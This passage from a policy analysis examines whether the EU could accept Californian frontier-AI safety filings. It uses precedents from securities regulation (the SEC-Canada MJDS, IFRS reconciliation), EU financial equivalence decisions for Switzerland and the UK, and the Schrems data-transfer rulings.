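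When American companies do want to raise money in Canada, they can often sell securities privately to institutions without a public prospectus. The Australian and New Zealand arrangement for prospectuses was just as lopsided. An EU–California arrangement probably would be too, since most frontier developers are American and few European ones are large enough for California to require a framework from them. An offer of equal treatment would therefore be worth much less to Europe than to California, though this isn't a reason to reject recognition.

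The Canadian case offers some encouragement about federal systems. Provincial regulation apparently stalled the SEC's later talks with Canada, but it did not prevent the MJDS. This was because a document is easier to accept than a whole supervisory system, and because the relevant companies were concentrated. Around 1990, more than 92 percent of the value of securities traded in Canada fell under the regulators of Ontario and Quebec. Frontier developers are similarly concentrated in California, so the EU could get much of the benefit of recognition by assessing that one state.

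### Why the system stopped at Canada

In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on two ways of easing securities offerings across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The three countries could agree on a common prospectus, or each could accept the others' documents. The SEC pursued the second approach and began with Canada alone, which was meant to be the first partner. Canada's disclosure rules and review practices were the closest to the SEC's.

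The SEC never finished extending the Canadian arrangement to a third country, and several developments probably removed the pressure to do so. Britain was adapting its prospectus rules to European directives. In 1990 the SEC made it easier for foreign companies to sell securities to large American institutions without registering them, and in 1999 it rewrote its main form for foreign companies around international disclosure standards. Companies from any foreign country could then use the same form, which was less generous than the Canadian arrangement but did not require the SEC to judge each country's regulators.

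Even the Canadian arrangement has had to be defended. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* records that the business law section of the New York State Bar Association objected to abolishing it, arguing that this would raise disclosure costs, bring back administrative obstacles and leave American investors with fewer Canadian securities. By then companies and investors had come to depend on the system, which is one reason it has lasted.

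### What reconciliation required

Until 2007, foreign companies that registered with the SEC could present accounts under other standards, but had to reconcile them to US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). They restated their profit and shareholders' equity under US rules and explained the differences.

Suppose a company earns $500 million before deducting the $100 million it spent developing a product. IFRS requires it to treat the development spending as an asset once the project meets certain tests, and spread the cost over the product's life. If that life is five years, the company deducts $20 million in the first year and reports a profit of $480 million. US GAAP would normally require it to deduct the full $100 million at once, for a profit of $400 million. The reconciliation would show the $80 million difference, so an investor could compare the company with an American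 competitor.

Such differences could be very large. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993, its German accounts for the year showed a profit of DM 615 million, while its American figures showed a loss of about DM 1.8 billion. German rules had let it draw on hidden reserves to support its profit. Those rules differed from US GAAP far more than IFRS did by 2007, but the gap explains why the SEC was slow to stop requiring US figures.

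### The 2007 decision and its conditions

The SEC's 2008 final rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*, ended the reconciliation requirement for foreign private issuers that used IFRS as issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the independent body that writes the standards. The rule applied to financial years ending after 15 November 2007, according to Mondaq's *SEC Allows Foreign Private Issuers to Use Financial Statements*. The company had to state without reservation that it complied with the IASB's version, and an outside auditor had to confirm this in an opinion.

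The IASB condition mattered because the EU had its own version of IFRS, which gave companies more freedom in hedge accounting, the rules for matching a financial contract with the risk it is meant to offset. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements* explains that compliance with the EU version alone would not qualify. Most European companies already met both versions, so few had to change anything.

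The SEC gave the rest a short transition. Mondaq's *Countdown to the Elimination of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements* reports that existing filers that had used the European exception could keep using it for two years if they reconciled their accounts to the IASB's standards. After that, they would have to comply with the IASB version or resume reconciling to US GAAP.

This condition was strict, even though the SEC was accepting standards that American companies could not use at home. It relied on one text controlled by a body outside both governments, and a foreign government could not alter that text and keep the benefit. An AI regulator could set the same kind of condition once a common reporting standard exists.

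### The EU's acceptance of American accounts

The EU accepted American accounts at nearly the same time. At a summit in April 2007, the EU and the US had promised to work toward letting companies use either US GAAP or IFRS in both markets by 2009. In December 2008 the European Commission decided that US GAAP was equivalent to the EU's version of IFRS from 1 January 2009, so an American company with securities on a European exchange could keep using its American accounts.

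The Commission treated foreign accounts as equivalent if they let investors reach a similar assessment of the company's finances and prospects, and so probably make the same decisions about buying, keeping or selling its securities. The figures did not have to match. The Commission also accepted Japan's standards as equivalent, and temporarily accepted those of several countries that were moving toward IFRS.

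For a safety document, the equivalent question would be whether officials would reach the same decision about a model from the Californian version as from the European one. This is a stricter test than comparing headings. A regulator could run it fairly by giving each version to a different group of reviewers and checking whether both groups asked for the same corrective measures. No regulator appears to have tried this.

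### What investors lost

Researchers who studied reconciliations while they existed generally found that investors used them. Chen and Sami (2008), in *Trading Volume Reaction to the Earnings Reconciliation from IAS to U.S. GAAP*, examined foreign companies in the United States that used international standards between 1995 and 2004. They found more unusual trading around the filing of an annual report when the gap between profit under international standards and profit under U.S. GAAP was larger.

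The gap remained when the SEC made its decision. Henry, Lin and Yang (2009), in *The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"*, studied reconciliations by 75 European companies for 2004 to 2006 and found that the two sets of figures had moved closer but still differed significantly, especially over pensions and goodwill (the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired). This suggested that investors would lose some useful information if reconciliation ended.

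In *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?*, Kim, Li and Li (2012) tested whether market conditions worsened for the shares of foreign companies using IFRS once those companies no longer had to reconcile their accounts to U.S. GAAP. They found no evidence that the shares became harder to trade or that better-informed traders gained a larger advantage. They also found no significant change in the companies' cost of equity, the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or the holdings of institutional investors. The companies did not make up for the missing figures by voluntarily publishing more information.

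These results conflict less than they seem to. A burst of trading shows that investors reacted to the reconciliation, but not how much worse off they would have been without it. Some may have traded because they disagreed about what it meant. The first study also covers mostly earlier years, when international standards were less developed and companies applied them less consistently. By 2007 professional investors knew IFRS much better and could estimate many of the differences themselves.

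The later finding also has a weakness, because the change took effect just as the financial crisis was disrupting share prices and trading everywhere, which would have made a small loss hard to detect. Most of the companies were also large and followed by many analysts. Overall, the evidence suggests that the average investor in such companies lost little, but it is weak for smaller companies with unusual accounts.

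The evidence also transfers poorly to AI. Researchers could use share prices and trading costs to look for lost information, but no market price would move if the AI Office received a less informative document, and the first sign of the loss could be an accident. That favors starting with an equivalent of reconciliation, in which a developer that files a Californian framework in Brussels attaches a statement of where the European requirements would have led to a different answer. If officials found after a few years that these statements never affected their decisions, they could drop the requirement.

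### Who counts as foreign

The US defers to foreign documents partly because it assumes the company also answers to a serious regulator at home. In its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (June 2025), the SEC asked whether that was still true and requested comments on the definition of a foreign private issuer, but did not propose a rule.

A foreign company currently loses foreign private issuer status only if Americans hold more than half of its voting shares and it also has one of three ties to the United States: most of its directors or executives, most of its assets, or its main administration. The quality of the home country's disclosure rules is not part of the test. Freshfields' *SEC Revisits Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* reports that the most common home jurisdictions were Canada and the United Kingdom in 2003, and the Cayman Islands and China in 2023.

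About 55 percent of these companies had little or no trading in their shares outside the United States. Katten's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Foreign Private Issuer Definition and Accommodations* dates this figure to fiscal year 2023, while Mayer Brown's *Responses to the SEC's Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) gives 2024. The earlier date fits better with the SEC release's other comparisons. In either case, many companies received lighter US treatment because of foreign rules that might have required very little of them.

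Debevoise's *SEC to Consider Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) lists several remedies the SEC offered. The agency could tighten the existing test, require some trading on a foreign market or a listing on a major foreign exchange, or assess each country's rules itself. It also raised the possibility of new mutual recognition systems like the one with Canada. The SEC had dropped that idea in the 1990s and now revived it as a way to keep deferring to home-country rules for companies from well-regulated countries while withdrawing that deference from others.

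Recognition risks giving an AI developer credit for being based somewhere even if few rules bind it there. Limiting recognition to developers bound by California's law, and making it conditional on the state enforcing that law, would avoid this.

### The warning about the IASB's money

Recognition based on a common standard also depends on the organization that maintains the standard. On 10 September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in Paris that if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision. Thomson Reuters' *Chair Paul Atkins SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies Use of Global Accounting* links the warning to the IASB's newer sister board, which writes sustainability standards and competes with the IASB for their parent organization's attention and money.

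Atkins objected to more than the budget. *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*, by Romanek, quotes him as wanting the foundation that oversees both boards to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues". He also warned against using accounting standards to pursue political or social goals. His worry about funding was genuine, but it gave him a chance to press a foreign standard-setter on a subject the Trump administration disliked.

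The foundation replied that it was halfway through a two-year program to find a long-term funding strategy, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*. *IFRS Foundation update* (Madelain, 2025), a presentation from the same month, listed the organization's weaknesses as including "erosion or uncertainties on funding model" and the fact that companies can use the standards without paying for them.

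If the SEC did reverse itself, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto could have to produce figures under US accounting rules again after nearly twenty years, even if nothing about their own accounts had changed. Any body that wrote a common standard for AI safety documents would be vulnerable in the same way, and would probably start with less money and fewer users who would object to losing the standard.

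### What followed in 2026

The SEC did not restore reconciliation, and its wider review has moved slowly. Its official agenda of 14 May listed changes to foreign private issuer eligibility at the proposed rule stage (SEC 2026), with a target of October (Cleary Gottlieb 2026). In September the existing tests still applied (Mondaq, *Client Update*). The SEC does not appear to have issued the proposal by late November, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) surveyed the agency's main reforms.

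In May the SEC proposed lighter reporting and easier share offerings for American companies, but it largely left foreign issuers out until it had finished reviewing the definition of a foreign issuer, Pinsent Masons reports. Canadian companies that use the MJDS are in the same position, according to Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*. If the proposals become final, the special rules for foreign companies could no longer be much lighter than the ordinary American ones.

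Zepralka, Zaefen and Walsh (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown, see a lasting move away from deference. Mondaq's *Foreign Private Issuers In 2026* summarizes their view that the SEC is bringing foreign companies closer to American reporting norms and may give Chinese ones extra attention. The unfinished review gives their view some support, but the SEC's most concrete decision of the year partly favored deference.

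In December 2025 Congress ended the exemption that let directors and officers of foreign private issuers avoid reporting their share dealings to the SEC. According to BCLP's *SEC Grants Conditional Exemption to Section 16 Reporting*, the same act let the agency exempt people who were subject to "substantially similar requirements" abroad. On 5 March 2026 the SEC exempted directors and officers of companies from Canada, Chile, the European Economic Area, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Issues Order Granting Directors and Officers of Certain Foreign Private Issuers* (2026) notes that the order names the accepted regulation in each place and that the SEC may add others.

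The relief also applies person by person. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that a director gets it only by reporting under the foreign regulation, so one board member could qualify while another did not. Because the order bases relief on compliance with a named rule rather than on how foreign the company is, it avoids the main fault in the definition of a foreign private issuer. The Commission could likewise list the sections of Californian law it accepts.

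### Which AI documents have a standard and an auditor

IFRS accounts filed with the SEC have two protections. The IASB's standards set out how the company must measure what it reports, and an auditor who can be sued or lose a license gives an opinion on the accounts. American inspectors must be able to examine the auditor's work, a requirement China long resisted. The main frontier AI documents have neither protection in full.

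| Document | Shared standard | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework and model report | The Code of Practice, which only the EU uses | Independent evaluators test many models, but need not confirm that the documents are accurate |
| Californian framework and transparency report | None; developers choose their own risk thresholds | None required |
| Illinois disclosures | None shared with the EU | An outside party must evaluate the developer's models |
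| Incident reports on either side | None in force, though the EU has tried to align with the OECD | None required |

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. An evaluator might spend two weeks testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks and report the result accurately. The developer could still describe that result selectively, leave out a worse test or exaggerate the model's safeguards. A financial auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole, including whether they present the company's position fairly.

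The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promises outside auditors but sets no common standard for their audits, so two auditors could approve very different documents. Developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. Companies do the same for financial audits, but governments license those auditors, set rules on their independence and inspect their work.

The Canadian precedent began with two sets of disclosure rules and relied on official review, which suggests that regulators could accept AI documents before such a profession exists. The AI Office is the more plausible reviewer, since it receives full documents and can question developers. California could rely on that review if the office agreed to tell it when a document was inadequate. California has no matching review, so for now Brussels would have to read a Californian framework as closely as one written for the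 AI Office.

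## Whether recognition survives politics: Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Even if the AI Office found that a Californian framework contained all the information it needed, a developer would want to know how long the Commission would keep accepting it. The EU's equivalence decisions in finance offer the most relevant evidence, because the Commission can make and end them unilaterally. Switzerland lost its equivalence decision for share trading in 2019 during an unrelated dispute. After Brexit, the United Kingdom received a decision for clearing houses but not for share trading, although it had started with the EU's own rules in both areas.

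### How the Commission grants and ends equivalence

By July 2019 the European Commission had made more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries. Its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) explains the process. The Commission first weighs the likely benefit to EU markets. It then examines the foreign rules and supervision with the country's authorities, often with help from ESMA or the EU's banking and insurance authorities. The foreign system must achieve the same outcomes as EU law, and the Commission demands stronger assurances from countries whose markets EU firms use heavily. It generally publishes a draft for 30 days of comment before adopting a decision.

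Besides the legal criteria, the Commission considers sanctions, money laundering, tax cooperation and "other relevant external policy priorities", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any diplomatic dispute. A country has no right to an assessment, or to a positive decision even if it can show that it meets every criterion.

The Commission can limit a decision to certain firms or products, attach conditions, or set an expiry date. The EU's supervisory authorities then monitor the country and report confidentially each year. If they find a problem, the Commission can open a review and then suspend or withdraw the decision. In its communication, the Commission promises dialogue with the country and mentions a possible transition period, but sets no minimum notice period.

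An expiry date weakens the foreign country's position further. The Commission has to adopt and justify a new decision to withdraw an open-ended one, but a time-limited decision ends if the Commission does nothing, which leaves the EU's courts with little to annul.

The European Parliament had asked in September 2018 for a clearer procedure for reviewing, suspending and withdrawing equivalence, according to a briefing from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars. The communication, published on 29 July 2019, described the Commission's practice more fully but did not reduce its discretion. Swiss equivalence had ended four weeks earlier, and the communication mentioned this in one sentence without explaining it.

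### Switzerland's one-year decision

From 3 January 2018, EU law required investment firms to trade shares that were regularly traded in the EU on an EU venue or on a foreign one that the Commission had recognized. The rule covered many Swiss shares. Without recognition, a Frankfurt broker could not have bought Nestlé shares in Zurich, their main market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* recognized the Swiss exchanges on 21 December 2017. The Commission tested Swiss law against four conditions and found that it met all of them: effective authorization and supervision of exchanges, clear rules for admitting securities, regular disclosure by companies, and protection against insider dealing and manipulation.

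The decision nevertheless expired after a year. When considering whether to extend it, the Commission was to look "in particular" at progress towards a treaty to create common institutions for Switzerland's agreements with the EU. That treaty had no bearing on how well Swiss officials supervised stock exchanges.

The European Commission (2017) defended the link by saying that Switzerland's unusually close commercial ties with the EU required a special framework. The member states had also agreed to give Switzerland no further market access until the treaty was in place, and 27 of them backed the decision. According to Agence Europe's *Equivalency of stock exchanges*, the Swiss government immediately criticized the time limit, though it also hoped to conclude the treaty by the end of 2018. Eight days before the decision on Switzerland, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision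 (EU) 2017/2320* (2017) had recognized American exchanges under the same law.

The Commission had at least given Switzerland a year's public warning of its condition, but the Swiss government could not easily meet it. Swissinfo reported in late 2018 that, after more than four years of negotiation, the draft treaty faced opposition from across Swiss politics. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) extended recognition by six months, to 30 June 2019. The Commission then let recognition lapse, citing the lack of progress on the treaty, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Look back*.

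### The Swiss counter-measure

Switzerland had prepared for this in November 2018, when its government adopted an ordinance that required foreign venues to obtain Swiss recognition before they could trade certain Swiss companies' shares. Swissinfo reported that venues in New York, Singapore and Hong Kong could qualify, but those in the EU could not. The finance ministry activated the ban on EU venues on 1 July 2019, the day after equivalence ended, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025).

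The ban worked because the EU's own rule covered only shares regularly traded in the EU. Once EU venues had to stop trading Nestlé shares, the rule no longer covered them, and the Frankfurt broker could keep buying them in Zurich. The Zurich exchange badly needed such customers. Firms from the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA) made up almost 60 percent of its foreign participants, according to the legal journal CapLaw (2025).

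More than 300 Swiss shares stopped trading on European venues, according to Markets Media's *Spreads widen for Swiss equity trading*. Trading in them moved to Zurich. SIX, which runs the main Swiss exchange, went from handling 70 percent of trading in Swiss stocks to nearly 100 percent, according to its president in Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*. The EU's pressure also failed to produce the treaty, and Switzerland abandoned the negotiations in May 2021.

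### What the split cost investors

Bruegel's early analysis, *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status*, found Swiss shares and the Swiss exchange neither worse nor better off. A later study by Dzieliński, Hagströmer and Qu looked more closely at the cost of each trade, comparing Swiss shares before and after the loss of equivalence with a control group of German shares. Markets Media's *Plato Publishes Research on Fragmentation & Market Quality* (2025) summarizes the study.

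They measured the bid-ask spread (the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell) and depth (the quantity available at the quoted prices). They also split the Swiss shares into two groups, those for which rival venues had been offering better prices or much of the depth and those for which rivals had mattered less.

| Change after July 2019 | Swiss shares with strong competition | Other Swiss shares | German shares |
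|---|---|---|---|
| Effective bid-ask spread | +23% | +5% | about +5% |
| Depth | −33% | −17% | −7% |

A 23 percent increase would widen a 10-cent spread to 12.3 cents. German spreads widened too, so some of the increase probably reflects conditions across Europe. Allowing for this leaves an increase of about 18 percentage points for Swiss shares with strong competition and almost none for the others. Depth fell more in both groups than in Germany.

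Companies with a stake in the result disagreed about how the change affected trading. Reuss (2020), in *Finding a New Balance*, wrote that spreads on the Swiss exchange were largely unaffected and that depth had improved. Reuss headed the exchange, which had just gained its rivals' business. Virtu, a large trading firm active on many European venues, estimated that shares in small and medium-sized Swiss companies had become 20 percent more expensive to trade, according to a Financial Times report carried by Swissinfo. Virtu's data ended in August, only two months after the change.

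The academic study deserves more weight because it used a control group and covered both the Swiss exchange alone and all venues combined. It suggests that the dispute imposed modest costs, mainly on people trading shares for which competition had been working well. Many of them were EU investors, whom the trading rule was supposed to protect.

### How the Swiss dispute ended

The EU eventually narrowed the trading obligation. According to Loyens & Loeff, since 28 March 2024 it has covered only shares whose international identification number comes from an EEA country. Most Swiss shares have numbers beginning with "CH", so EU firms no longer need an equivalence decision to buy them in Zurich.

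Switzerland responded by lifting its ban on EU venues from 1 May 2025, almost six years after imposing it, but the EU has not restored formal recognition. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) said Switzerland would keep seeking it.

This suggests that the Commission could more safely ease the burden of AI documents by revising its own rules. For example, it could let any provider submit a document written for another law if it contains the information specified in the Code of Practice. The Commission would not have to judge California or the United States, so it would have no special status to withdraw during a dispute with either. This would save developers less work than full recognition, because they would still have to meet every European requirement.

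### Share trading after Brexit

Britain left the EU in January 2020 but remained under EU rules until a transition period ended that December. It had copied EU financial law into its own, so the two sets of rules were then practically identical. The Commission still did not recognize British share-trading venues. EU firms therefore had to move trades covered by the trading obligation to venues inside the EU, and many of London's trading platforms had already opened branches in Amsterdam.

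The effect was immediate. The table shows average daily trading in billions of euros, using figures from the exchange operator Cboe reported in Gulf Today's *Amsterdam displaces London as EU's top stocks centre after Brexit* (2021) and Jones's *Swiss volumes help London catch up with Amsterdam in share trading* (2021).

| City | 2020 | January 2021 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 17.5 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
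| Amsterdam | 2.6 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

London lost about half its trading in a month but a much smaller share of its jobs, because traders could stay there and send their orders to Dutch venues. Analysts quoted in DutchNews' *Amsterdam overtakes London as European share trading hub* (2021) did not expect thousands of jobs to move.

Part of London's recovery by March came from trading in Swiss shares. Switzerland and Britain restored normal trading in February 2021, after Britain recognized Swiss exchanges and Switzerland lifted its ban on British ones. London had handled about €1.2 billion a day in Swiss shares before the ban, so the return of that trading could explain more than half of the €2 billion increase between January and March.

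The Commission did not have to recognize British venues just because their rules were identical to the EU's. Its 2019 policy requires a country to keep meeting the criteria, and British politicians had promised to change the rules. That was a fair reason for caution, but it applied equally to British clearing houses, which the Commission did recognize.

### Why London's clearing houses kept access

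In September 2020 the Commission declared British clearing rules equivalent until June 2022. The European Commission (2025) later acknowledged that this was too little time to build enough clearing capacity in the EU. In February 2022 it extended equivalence to June 2025. In January 2025 *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) extended it again, until 30 June 2028.

ESMA then extended its recognition of three British clearing houses to the same date, Mondo Visione reported. ESMA classes two of them, LCH and ICE Clear Europe, as Tier 2, the category for foreign clearing houses important enough to affect the EU's financial stability.

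EU firms could leave London less easily for clearing than for share trading. A share purchase settles in a few days, and the firm can send its next order to Amsterdam, but a swap may last for decades, and the clearing house guarantees it throughout. Suppose a French bank has one set of swaps at LCH that would require a €100 million deposit on its own, and an opposite set that would require €90 million. If the two offset each other closely, LCH might require only about €10 million. If the bank had to hold one set in London and the other in Frankfurt, it could owe both deposits.

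A sudden end to recognition could therefore have caused large costs and disorder for EU banks. Finance industry associations lobbied for the 2025 extension, according to PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly*. The EU's financial services commissioner said it was "avoiding short-term risks" (Agence Europe's *Central counterparties, equivalence of UK and EU rules extended*).

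But the Commission also said the extension would give new EU legislation time to reduce "overreliance" on British clearing houses (EU Reporter, *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*). The EU has kept renewing access because withdrawing it would hurt the EU's own banks, and it is working to reduce that harm.

A recognized Californian filing would be closer to share trading. If the Commission stopped accepting it, the American model could stay on sale in Europe, but the developer would have to go back to writing the European documents. Europeans would lose very little, so the Commission could withdraw recognition without much domestic opposition. The disruption for the developer would also be limited if the Commission gave it time to file. Without notice, a company that had relied on its Californian model report might need weeks or months to assemble the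 fuller evidence that the Code requires.

### Withdrawals on technical grounds

On the day of the 2019 communication, the Commission repealed equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, the first time it had repealed such decisions. It renewed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

The European Commission says it withdrew recognition because the five countries no longer met the rules on rating agencies, which the EU had tightened in 2013. They chose not to change their laws because too little business depended on recognition. The Commission had told them what it planned, let them respond and published the drafts for comment. Any government that loses recognition this way can at least see which legal change would restore it.

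Technical withdrawals would still be a problem for AI, because the EU could cause them by updating its own rules. The Code of Practice may have to change as models gain new capabilities, and California would then have to amend its statute or risk losing recognition. Unlike the five countries, California would have many affected companies lobbying for the amendment, but its legislators might object to rewriting state law whenever the EU revised its code.

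### The Berne agreement

Switzerland and Britain chose a more durable arrangement for part of their financial relationship when they signed the Berne Financial Services Agreement in 2023. It provides for mutual recognition based on regulatory outcomes, with regular cooperation between supervisors. According to Loyens & Loeff, London venues can admit companies listed in Switzerland using documents approved by Swiss reviewers, with small additions. The agreement covers wholesale business with professional clients, and sales to ordinary investors remain under the host country's rules.

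The agreement is a treaty, so neither government can end it by letting it expire, which is how the Commission ended Swiss equivalence. A treaty can also require each side to give notice and consult before it changes its rules or withdraws recognition, which gives firms time to prepare.

The Swiss-UK agreement hasn't yet been tested by a serious dispute between the two governments, which had unusually good reasons to conclude it. Both have large financial centers and had lost access to EU markets. The EU and California have no comparable shared grievance. The Swiss-UK agreement is limited to professional clients, and the closest equivalent for the EU and California would be to begin by recognizing only company-wide safety frameworks.

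### Brussels and Washington

The EU and the United States are already in a dispute over digital rules that could affect AI recognition. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, they promised to address unjustified barriers to digital trade. Days later, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory toward American technology companies. That November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in the EU's digital rules. These complaints mainly concerned laws on online platforms and digital markets, but frontier AI duties also fall largely on American companies.

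The US government also opposes new AI rules in general. On 1 September 2026, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. EU commissioner Virkkunen replied that the two systems differed little in practice, because the EU regulates in advance while the United States often relies on court cases, and she pointed to hundreds of state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

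Virkkunen's argument could help justify recognition, since it lets Brussels credit American protections without waiting for Washington to endorse them. But it overstates the similarity. A lawsuit after an accident may compensate victims and change a company's conduct, but it doesn't give the AI Office a model report before release.

Trade talks could distort the decision in either direction. The Commission might accept Californian filings to avoid a tariff, without the careful comparison that recognition is supposed to require. European critics would then have good reason to attack the decision, and a later Commission to reverse it. Or the Commission might refuse or withdraw recognition to put pressure on Washington. This would resemble the Swiss case but be even more unfair, because California has no power over American trade policy, whereas Swiss ministers could have signed the treaty that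 Brussels wanted.

Since the November 2026 midterm elections, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact. Its officials hope that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders.

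A pact could make recognition easier by giving both sides a common standard, but it would not guarantee it. In finance, the Commission says that following international standards does not automatically make a country equivalent, even when EU law follows the same standards. The president also keeps control of American trade policy and diplomacy whatever happens in Congress, so the election has improved the prospects for talks more than for an agreement.

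The Commission also faces pressure within the EU. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to enforce the frontier AI rules fully, using fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to verify what developers say about their own models. The Commission would therefore find it hard to defend relying on California unless it could show that state officials were checking developers' claims.

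### Is discretion the price of opening?

The Commission's defenders can argue that it grants equivalence readily because it can withdraw the decision later. A unilateral decision opens the EU's market without years of treaty negotiation, and often without requiring the same access in return. If the Commission had to promise ten years of recognition, it would sensibly examine each country for longer and approve fewer. It must also be able to act quickly if a foreign supervisor stops doing its job.

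The overall record supports this argument. By mid-2019 the Commission had repealed only five of more than 280 decisions, all for clear technical reasons. But this low rate understates the risk to valuable decisions, because many of the decisions concerned small markets or obscure provisions that no politician had reason to fight over. Access to Swiss and British share trading, by contrast, was valuable enough to be useful in a negotiation. Recognition of frontier AI filings would attract similar political attention.

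The argument also justifies less discretion than the Commission claimed in the Swiss case. A host needs to be free to respond to risks in the area it regulates, but that doesn't require using a finding about stock exchanges to get an institutional treaty signed. In its 2017 decision, the Commission said the time limit would protect the integrity of EU financial markets, although it had just found that Switzerland met every condition for protecting it. The Commission could have dropped the link to the treaty without losing any protection against poor supervision.

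A decision recognizing filings under California's AI law could let the Commission suspend recognition at once if the law lapsed or the state stopped enforcing it. To suspend recognition for any other reason, the Commission would have to give, say, twelve months' notice and explain how the suspension related to AI safety. Developers could then rely on a Californian filing without keeping a full set of European documents ready in case recognition ended.

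The Commission could write these limits into a decision of its own. That would make a politically motivated withdrawal slower and more embarrassing but not impossible, because a later Commission could amend the decision.

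## Whether recognition survives the courts: transatlantic data transfers

Limits like these would restrain the Commission, but the EU's courts can still annul a decision that the Commission wants to keep. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice struck down adequacy decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. A third decision, from 2023, is now before the court on appeal.

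### What an adequacy decision does

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it stays protected there. Suppose a Spanish hotel chain wants an American firm to run its payroll. If the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, finding that the United States adequately protects data sent to that firm, the chain can transfer its employees' details without further authorization. Otherwise, it usually needs a contract with the firm that includes the Commission's standard clauses. A multinational can also adopt binding corporate rules for transfers within its own group. According to Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), an adequacy decision is by far the simplest and broadest of these options.

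The Commission could not approve the United States as a whole, because the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, relies instead on its general power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices.

The EU and US used that power to build a partial system, which Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes as self-certification. An American company declares to the US Department of Commerce that it follows a set of privacy principles, and makes the same promise publicly. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. The Commission's finding covers only companies that have certified themselves.

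| Arrangement | In force | Main protection against US surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | None of substance | Struck down in *Schrems I* |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | A presidential directive and an ombudsperson | Struck down in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | An executive order and a review court | Upheld in *Latombe*, now on appeal |

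### Safe Harbor and the "essentially equivalent" test

Safe Harbor let companies depart from its privacy principles when US national security required it. This exception drew much more attention after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 how American agencies collected data from large technology companies. Schrems complained to Ireland's data protection authority about transfers by Facebook, whose European subsidiary was in Dublin. The authority replied that the Commission's decision bound it, and an Irish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

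In *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice held that a national authority must be able to investigate such a complaint even if the Commission has approved the foreign country, but that only the Court can invalidate the Commission's decision. It also interpreted "adequate" protection to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may protect people by different means, but those means must work in practice.

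Safe Harbor failed because the Commission had not established that American law limited surveillance or gave Europeans a remedy against it. The court said that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violated the essence of the right to private life. It also said that a law violated the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gave people no way to see or correct their data through the courts.

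The test resembles financial regulators' outcomes-based method, but it leaves the Commission less room to compromise. When the CFTC found a gap in European derivatives rules, it could keep its own rule on that subject. The Commission could not fill a gap in American surveillance law by imposing another duty on Facebook, because Facebook cannot stop the government from using its legal powers.

### Privacy Shield

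Privacy Shield kept self-certification and tightened the duties of participating companies. To address surveillance, the Commission relied on a presidential directive that restricted how agencies could use data collected in bulk. Europeans could also complain to an ombudsperson in the State Department.

Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint against Facebook, and the case returned to the Court of Justice. In *Schrems II*, the court found that US surveillance programs were not limited to what was strictly necessary. One of them operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The court also found that Europeans could not enforce the directive's limits in American courts. The ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, because the office belonged to the executive and could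 not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

The ruling took effect immediately. The court upheld the standard contractual clauses but required companies using them to check whether the destination country's laws would let the recipient honor them.

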